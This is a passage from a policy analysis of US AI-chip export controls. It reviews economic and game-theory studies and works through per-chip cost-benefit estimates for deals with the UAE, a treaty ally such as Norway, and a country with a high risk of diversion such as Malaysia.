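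They recommend putting a price on exports, whereas most export law either permits or bans them. In their model, a ban makes sense only when the best tax is high and the government has no more precise tool. The 25 per cent tariff on H200s bound for China resembles such a price, as does Schneider's proposal to charge the Gulf three times the market rate.

Other work counts only what the seller loses. In *Decoupling Risks*, a study for the think tank ITIF, Long (2025) estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Chinese firms would gain only about $9 billion of those sales, and South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain most of the rest. But the estimate covers chips of all kinds, and none of those suppliers could replace Nvidia's best AI chips in such numbers. Long concludes that the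 United States should keep controls to a minimum, which follows only if one gives little weight to the security benefits the estimate leaves out.

Lost sales also affect research. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, describe export controls as a tax on the companies whose lead the government wants to protect. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that chip controls had cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion. They accept that losing a customer may change nothing in the short run, because Nvidia sells every chip it can get, but argue that companies decide how much to invest in research and production based on the size of the market they expect in later years.

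For the Gulf, their argument implies a slightly higher *b* and less displacement over the long run. But they would keep strict controls and compensate the companies with research tax credits, so the argument alone does not favour more exports.

Commey assumes that a buyer who is refused access finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If a Gulf company would need four years on average to find a supplier comparable to Nvidia, λ is 0.25, and the chance that it has one is 39 per cent after two years and 71 per cent after five. A refusal therefore delays the company, but with less effect each year. The constant rate is a simplification, since Huawei's new chips arrive in steps. Commey also found that each of his four release policies was best for some inputs, and that how often each was best depended strongly on the ranges he allowed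 for those inputs. The result of the calculation here depends on its inputs in the same way.

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses Stackelberg games, game-theory models in which one player moves first and the other responds, to show how American controls force China into costly choices. A note on alliances is more relevant to compute deals. It points out that the United States can use its dominance in chips to win allies' cooperation, but that too much dominance makes them fear being trapped in policies against their interests.

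*GPS-Bench* (2026) replaces the equations with language models that play governments and companies. In a simulation of the chip controls, the players formed 77 coalitions, none of which crossed the US-China divide, and the undecided states joined the Western side. When the rules required each player to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed the divide. Because the result changed with the rules, and language models may just repeat what they have read about real governments, this is weak evidence that the Gulf states would stay loyal.

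### Three kinds of deal

The same three conditions give different answers for the UAE, a treaty ally and a country with a high risk of diversion.

| Deal | Security and control | Partner and site | Without the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, licences of autumn 2025 | Limited quantity; undisclosed conditions | Hedging between two powers; site not yet attacked | Some American companies had chips they couldn't power |
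| UAE, rule of July 2026 | No ceiling and no published chip conditions for G42 | Fought alongside the United States; sites under attack | The newest chips were becoming scarcer |
| UAE, since November 2026 | Large Chinese rentals need a licence; otherwise as in July | As in July | Long queue for the newest chips |
| Treaty ally with spare power | Few special terms; same limit on Chinese rentals | Defence treaty; lower risk of rupture | Depends on how soon America could power the chips |
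| Local buyer in a high-diversion country | Licence needed; weak record of preventing smuggling | Varies | A small buyer might obtain Huawei chips |

### The UAE under its successive terms

The autumn 2025 terms probably helped the United States, because American operators were to run most of the campus, at least one of them had chips it could not plug in, and G42's first authorisation was small. G42's purchase looks bad for the United States by itself, since a chip that G42 runs shows a loss of 0.35 in the example. It makes sense as a concession to secure the larger American share, provided the undisclosed conditions were as strict as officials claimed.

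The July 2026 rule weakened this case. It lets G42 buy chips without limit until April 2027 and doesn't preserve the reported 80/20 split, so *u* could fall. Displacement was probably rising too. If it had reached 0.7, the original package would gain only 0.01 per chip, and each chip for G42 would lose 0.75. The UAE made no visible new concessions in return. Its conduct in the war made a rupture less likely, but the attacks on Amazon's data centres increased the risk of losing a site.

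The November rule reduced the danger of Chinese rentals but changed nothing else. If it cuts the leak from 5 to 2 per cent, it adds 0.06 per chip. The rule could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

On present evidence, the American-run part of the campus still meets the conditions if the newest chips are not displacing too much computing in the United States, but G42's unlimited access does not. Delivery figures for each operator are the evidence most likely to change this conclusion. If G42 has received only a small share of the chips, the package is still close to the 2025 version, but if it has bought heavily under the waiver, the United States has given up much more for the same site.

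### A treaty ally with spare power

Suppose American companies again run four-fifths of the chips at a site in Norway, the leak is 1 per cent, the chance of rupture or loss is 5 per cent, and Norway would never have bought from Huawei. With displacement still at 0.3, the deal gains 0.53 per chip, only 0.12 more than the Gulf deal. An ally's reliability is a poor reason to export chips that would otherwise have run at home, because at a displacement of 0.9 the Norwegian deal loses 0.07 per chip.

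The deal easily meets the first two conditions, and the ordinary rules may provide enough security for chips that hold no frontier model. The decision depends on whether the ally can power the chips much sooner than an American site could.

The formula assigns no value to an ally's own use of the chips, which matters for South Korea. Its buyers will run the chips themselves, so *u* is 0, and using the Norwegian values for everything else gives −0.27. But Samsung's use of a chip presumably has some value to the United States. If an ally's own use is worth more than about 0.27 of an American company's use, the result becomes positive. People who want to build up a group of allied countries would put the value well above that, while those who want all frontier development at home might not.

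### A country with a high risk of diversion

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Singapore have allegedly served as grey markets for China, and both now need licences.

Suppose a local company buys the chips, American companies rent a fifth of them, and 30 per cent of the computing power leaks. With the other original values, the result is −0.66. The Huawei argument is stronger here, since Malaysia is considering a project small enough for Huawei to supply. If the buyer would otherwise have got half its own chips from Huawei, the result rises only to −0.50, and the leak has to stay below 5 per cent for the deal to break even.

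The deal therefore fails the first condition, and the other two can't make up for that. The verdict would change if repeated inspections, recorded with serial numbers, had found nearly all earlier shipments in place. Better enforcement by the host might also change it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think that for India and South-East Asia, stronger export-control laws and enforcement matter more than the limits on investment in China that they want from the Gulf. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to act.

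But if an American company owns a data centre in the same country, runs most of the chips and keeps the leak to 5 per cent, the result is again +0.41. The November rule's exemption for American-owned recipients is therefore sensible if those companies know who their customers are, which the monthly reports alone won't show.
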